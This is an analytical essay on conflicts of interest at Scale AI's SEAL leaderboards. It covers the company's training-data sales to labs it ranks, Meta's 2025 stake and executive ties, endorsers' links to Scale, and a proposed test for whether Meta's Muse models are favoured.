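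Scale has since raised the commercial value of these votes. In *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, Liu (2025) announced prizes based entirely on the SEAL leaderboards and Showdown, including a "People's Favorite" decided by Showdown votes.

### Scale's safeguards

Scale AI's 2024 launch announcement contained a reasonable defence of its judges' competence. The company interviewed its experts, tested them on "golden tasks", which have known answers, and published its methods. Experts wrote the prompts from scratch, and the prompts and ratings went through several rounds of review.

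These measures address careless or unqualified judges, a weakness of community rankings, but not the conflict of interest. An excellent programmer who spends the week writing training answers for OpenAI will pass a golden task easily. Screening and repeated review might make the taste problem slightly worse if they teach judges and training-data writers the same style. In the announcement, Scale did not say whether it kept the two groups apart. It called itself a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs" without mentioning that it sold training data to some of those labs.

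Outside review could have addressed this. Scale said twice in the announcement that it planned to have trusted third parties review its work. There is no public sign that such a review took place, and in 2026 Truong and colleagues still listed it as planned. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI was one of the ranked developers, and its audit concerned broken tasks rather than Scale's conflicts of interest.

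### Endorsements and government work

Two people endorsed the leaderboards in the launch announcement, and both had connections to Scale.

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety later created Humanity's Last Exam with Scale, became an adviser to the company in November 2024, about six months after he endorsed its leaderboards. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that the role paid $12 a year and came with no equity. Hendrycks also advised Grok's developer, xAI, for $1 a year. An undated profile from the research training programme MATS, *Dan Hendrycks*, lists both roles. He therefore had almost no financial reason to praise Scale, but he told Fortune that he and the company had been collaborating on research and model evaluation "over the past year", which suggests that they were already research partners when he endorsed the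 leaderboards.

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, wrote that governments and the public needed "an independent, third-party like Scale". His office had hired Scale in February 2024, while he was still in charge, on a one-year contract to design tests for language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large language models* (2024). DefenseScoop's *Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first-ever Chief Digital and AI Officer, to depart* reported that he was due to leave on 15 April, six weeks before the leaderboards opened. He may well have admired the work he had seen, but he was endorsing a company that his own office had hired.

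In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, made Scale the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale said that SEAL and the institute would develop tests together, and that developers could volunteer for testing and then decide whether to share their results with the institute.

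This was a sign of confidence in Scale's technical ability, but the institute did not commit to auditing the SEAL leaderboards, and a developer with a poor result could keep it private. Scale's later work with Singapore has a similar limitation. In November 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced a test of 19 models on 1,860 legal scenarios, which Scale developed with the country's media and technology regulator. The regulator's involvement should make it harder for Scale to bias the choice of subject, but it doesn't affect the other rankings.

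### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose a way to earn trust without publishing a benchmark's questions. They would keep its content (the questions and answers) secret and publish its design (the skill it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). The SAT works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades.

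Truong and colleagues rate SEAL high on secrecy, low to moderate on openness of design, and moderate on trust. They rate NIST's face recognition tests high on trust. These ratings are their own judgements, and they used no survey or scoring method.

The comparison with NIST suggests that publishing the design would not be enough. NIST gets only a "moderate" for openness of design, not far above SEAL. It stands apart in the comparison because it is a government body with no commercial stake in the result. Even if Scale published an excellent definition of coding ability, a customer's annotators could still be judging that customer's model.

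Truong and colleagues are also somewhat unclear about what would become public. They list the rule for matching answers to a key as secret content in one place, and scoring criteria as part of the public design in another. This hardly matters for a test with short factual answers, but it matters a lot for SEAL's preference and rubric grading, because a vendor's taste would be easiest to spot in the instructions to the judges.

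The theoretical case for secrecy has a similar gap. It draws on economic models in which an examiner hides how much each part of a test counts, so that candidates spread their effort instead of cramming for one part. The examiner in these models wants real effort from the candidates, but Scale may have other motives because it also sells training data to some of the labs whose models it grades.

### Would disclosure help?

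Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their conflicts of interest, and that they copy the internal barriers financial firms put between departments, known as Chinese walls. Separate staff and annotators would reduce the overlap in tasks and taste, but the financial incentive would remain because the revenue would still go to the same company.

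The paper includes a screenshot of Scale's website naming OpenAI and Cohere as customers, so disclosing only that Scale sells data to AI labs would add little. It would be more useful for Scale to list what each ranked developer had bought, in which subjects, and whether the people who produced the data had also worked on the test. Outsiders could then check whether models did unusually well in the subjects where their developers had spent the most. Developers would probably resist, because the list would reveal what they are training their models to do.

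Others in the field now ask for more than disclosure. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It calls for evaluators that are not owned or governed by frontier developers and have no other significant business with those developers. The letter does not cover public leaderboards, but if it did, Scale's data sales alone would mean it failed to meet the standard.

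The forum's separate standard for evaluators, AEF-1, is weaker on ownership. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company they are testing owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also argues that it cannot prevent the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Similarly, a data vendor that discloses every past sale can still be influenced by the hope of future contracts.

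## What did Meta's investment change, and do the rankings favour Meta?

In June 2025 Meta, a long-standing customer of Scale, became part-owner of the company that ranks its models. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, for a new "superintelligence" team (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The deal valued Scale at over $29 billion, according to Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025).

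Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, and Meta's accounts treat the stake as giving it no significant influence over Scale's operations. RTÉ cited an unnamed source who said Meta did not plan to take a board seat, but Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. Lennon and Levinson (2025) likened him to any outside director in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, a post for customers. They said he would have no part in daily management and would have to withdraw from discussions where he had a conflict of interest.

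Wang's role has since grown. Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, describes him as Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. Meta has no vote, but the executive in charge of its AI chairs the board of a company that grades its models. A chair is unlikely to meddle with test questions but can have a say in who runs the company. Jason Droege, who became interim chief executive in June 2025, wrote that Wang and the board had chosen him.

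The deal also covered training data. Wilson Sonsini said that it would substantially expand the two companies' commercial relationship. *Meta’s $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that a big chunk of the money obliged Scale to do future work for Meta. That may be an overstatement, because Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment, which leaves only about half a billion dollars for everything else. Meta could still have ordered a great deal of data separately.

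### The people and customers who left

The most important departure for the rankings, apart from Wang's, was probably Summer Yue's. She set up and led SEAL, served as Wang's chief of staff, and left for Meta's Superintelligence Labs in July 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*. Meta gained someone who knew in detail how Scale built and graded its tests. She would not have known the questions Scale wrote after she left, and most of the boards on Scale's current page were added or changed after her departure. Wang told staff that only a few of Scale's 1,500 or so employees would follow him.

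Customers also pulled back, though it is hard to say how far. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties and that Microsoft and xAI were looking to reduce their work with Scale. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out, but its spokesperson told Metz that the phase-out had begun before the deal, that Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI needed more specialised expertise. A week earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had said the company intended to keep working with Scale.

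Some of this business may have resumed or never fully stopped. Faisal wrote in December 2026 that several clients had "paused" their work, but still named OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier data team serves. Meta is the only AI developer on Estrada's list of customers from that month, but the list names only four.

These departures matter for the rankings because having rival customers discouraged Scale from favouring any one of them. If Meta now accounts for a larger share of the data business, that deterrent is weaker. However, a reputation for favouring Meta's models would hurt Scale's applications business, which helps companies use whichever models suit them. Dina reported that the applications business was on track to overtake the data business within 18 months.

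### Customers' secrets and Scale's replies

Most of the reported alarm in June 2025 was about confidential information. A company that prepares training data for Google learns what Google is trying to teach its models, and competitors feared that Meta would now learn it too. Lennon and Levinson replied that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or its customers' confidential information. Droege repeated this in an interview reported in Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), saying that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything.

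Scale's security record was a concern. On 18 June, Lennon and Levinson wrote that Scale kept each customer's data securely isolated. A week later, Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, described a Business Insider investigation that found confidential training materials in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. Meta's files were among those exposed, so this looks like carelessness rather than favouritism.

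Even if Scale kept Google's secrets, it could still grade Google's models unfairly. Bansal and Maini had already argued that a data vendor's commercial interests could bias its leaderboards, and Meta's 49% stake gives Scale a stronger interest than an ordinary customer would. Scale would now struggle to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on ownership as well as the one on commercial ties.

Scale has said much less about the independence of its rankings. In a letter after the deal, Droege promised to stay "model-agnostic" and to develop "unbiased leaderboards" covering the strengths and weaknesses of every model, but he did not describe any new safeguard for the rankings. Lennon and Levinson did not mention leaderboards. Their promise about internal systems should keep Meta away from unpublished test questions, but it doesn't cover how Scale chooses its tests or judges the answers.

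### Where Meta's models rank

Meta's current model family, Muse, led at least five of the 19 boards on Scale Labs' leaderboard page on 22 October 2026. The count could be higher because the page's text omits the leaders' names on two of the other boards.

| Board | What it tests | Muse models in the top three | Leading score | Best rival in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Support for people in crisis | 3 | 88.39 ± 0.93 | None |
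| HiL-Bench | Asking for missing information | 2 | 79.67 ± 4.17 | GPT-6 Astra, 65.32 ± 5.19 |
| MCP Atlas | Using software tools | 1 | 88.10 ± 1.95 | Claude Fable 5.1, 87.20 ± 2.05 |
| Professional Reasoning, finance | Financial problems | 3 | 59.54 ± 1.66 | None |
| Professional Reasoning, legal | Legal problems | 3 | 61.56 ± 1.72 | None |

The MCP Atlas result is effectively a tie. If the two models' margins of error are independent, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.8 points, three times Muse's lead. Muse clearly wins on HiL-Bench, where it leads by 14 points with a margin of error of about 7.

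Meta had five first places on the page, the same as Anthropic, while OpenAI had four and Google three. Meta's count is notable only because the company was further behind Anthropic on broad rankings elsewhere. A Muse model stood fourth on the Vals Index in early October. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That gap is large, even if the comparison is slightly unfair to Meta. Scale's October boards featured the older Fable 5.1, and the 44 is not for the version called Muse Wonder Full.

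Other developers led all of Scale's coding boards and the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether agents can do paid remote work. They also led RSI Bench, a test of AI research skills that Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, announced in December. RSI Bench gives an agent a working baseline on each of 45 tasks and then scores its improved version on a hidden test:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{baseline}}$$

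An agent that raises accuracy from 11% to 74%, for example, closes 63 of the 89 available points, or 71% of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%. The next three models that Yi and Gosai name also came from Anthropic and OpenAI. A judge's taste can have little effect on such a score, because the hidden test measures things like accuracy directly.

### Why might Muse do well on these boards?

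The innocent explanation is that Muse is very good at these particular tasks. A broad index averages over many skills, so a model can trail on the index while leading on a few of those skills. The HiL-Bench result is the most likely to reflect a real strength, because Muse Wonder beat a leading OpenAI model there by a wide margin. Meta also has an obvious reason to train its models to support people in crisis, because so many people use its consumer apps.

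But the order of the Muse models is odd. Muse Wonder was Meta's most capable line when it came out in October, yet it scored about three points below Muse Spark 1.3 on the legal board, a slightly larger gap than chance would easily explain. On DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2 beat its successor, and Muse Glimmer 30B, whose name suggests a fairly small model, came third. General ability does not explain why a small Muse model outscored every competitor's model on the board, but something the Muse models share might, such as training on similar conversations or a style that the grader scores highly.

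Missing competitors would also explain the result. Scale's main page lists only the top three models, so readers can't tell from it whether the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google finished lower on DistressBench or were never tested. The same uncertainty affects the finance and legal boards, but it affects HiL-Bench and MCP Atlas less because leading rivals appear in their top three.

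Meta may have trained on public questions. The HiL-Bench tasks are public, and Scale published the original Professional Reasoning tasks with their grading criteria in 2025. A developer can use such criteria in training to reward its model for exactly the points that will be graded. But Meta's rivals could have done the same, so public questions would explain Meta's lead only if Meta used them more than its rivals did.

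The data Meta buys from Scale is a more distinctive advantage. Scale recruits lawyers, finance professionals and other experts to write training examples, and it has a large contract with Meta. If Google and OpenAI were buying less, Meta would have had more training tasks that resembled Scale's tests. Part of the benefit could be real skill at law or finance.

The graders' taste could add to this. Scale Labs says that people generally define the grading criteria and language models apply them. Muse's answers may match the preferences of the people who write the criteria, most plausibly on the legal and finance boards and perhaps on DistressBench. Taste should matter much less on the coding tests, where Muse does not lead. That pattern is consistent with a taste bias, but also with Meta having focused on conversation and professional advice instead of code.

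Crude, deliberate favouritism seems the least likely of these explanations. Meta's weak results on the coding boards count against the idea that Scale inflated its scores. Scale also does not appear to have created these tests to show off Muse, since Liu lists MCP Atlas and Professional Reasoning among the boards behind Scale's 2025 awards, and Meta released the first Muse models in 2026. Subtler favouritism is harder to rule out, such as testing Meta's models promptly and its rivals' late, or giving prominence to boards where Meta does well.

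On the finance board, Scale gives Muse Spark 1.1 a margin of error of 0.14, less than a tenth of the margin for either of the two Muse models above it. Scale probably calculated it differently or made a mistake. This doesn't change the order of the three models, but an outsider testing for bias would need to know which explanation is right.

### Comparing Meta's ranks before and after the deal

All of these explanations predict the same thing, a Muse model at the top of the board, so the ranking can't distinguish between them. A comparison over time could do better. It would measure whether Meta's standing at Scale improved more than its standing on similar tests run by others:

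$$\text{excess gain} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

*S* is the share of rival models that Meta's best model beats on Scale's leaderboards, and *E* is the same share on other leaderboards. Suppose Meta went from beating 40% of rivals to beating 80% at Scale, and from 40% to 60% elsewhere. The excess gain would be 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points. Subtracting the outside gain removes the part that comes from Meta's models getting better.

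Scale's leaderboards provide only a limited baseline for Meta's rankings before the investment. At the launch in May 2024, Meta's only top-three place was Llama 3 70B's third in instruction following, and none of the four original boards is on the October 2026 page. Comparing third place in instruction following with first place in crisis support would confuse a change in Meta's models with a change in the skill tested. A fair comparison would need tests of the same skills in both periods, with the same rival models, on Scale's leaderboards and on others.

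Even a clear excess gain would not show whether Scale had favoured Meta or sold it useful data. Retesting an old model could help distinguish these explanations. Llama 3's weights are public, so Scale or anyone else with the questions could run it today against rivals of the same age. If the graders had begun to favour Meta after the deal, perhaps by recognising a familiar style, Llama 3 should do better under the new grading than under the old. Data bought after the deal could not explain the improvement, because Meta had already finished training the model. The test would not detect a bias from before 2025, when Meta was already a customer.

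Llama 4 Maverick ranked low on SEAL Showdown five months after the deal, which points against immediate favouritism, although this is only one model on one leaderboard. Meta had released the model before it invested, so Llama 4 could have benefited if ownership had led Scale to tilt the voting towards Meta.

### Who still relies on Scale's tests?

AI developers kept using Scale's benchmarks when some of them cut back on its data. OpenAI and Anthropic reported SWE-Bench Pro scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. Scale also still attracts outside researchers, about 60 of whom contributed tasks to RSI Bench.

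Governments have kept working with Scale too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) began a collaboration with Scale in July 2026, more than a year after the deal, and their first joint test appeared in November. According to Sehwag, the test has 1,100 questions written by legal professionals who know Singapore law. In 760 of them, the writers left out a fact that the model needs, and a simulated user supplies it if the model asks. Three AI models judge the answers against 12,546 criteria that experts wrote. Scale and IMDA chose these judges by comparing their assessments with human experts' assessments, which is a useful check on the judges but doesn't test the criteria.

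This test combines two of the skills on which Muse leads Scale's rankings, legal reasoning and asking for missing information. If those leads reflect real ability, Muse should do well on it. Sehwag reports that the best of the 19 models met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search, but doesn't name that model or say whether any of Meta's models were tested. Scale plans to release part of the benchmark, so others will be able to run Muse on it and grade the answers with their own judges.
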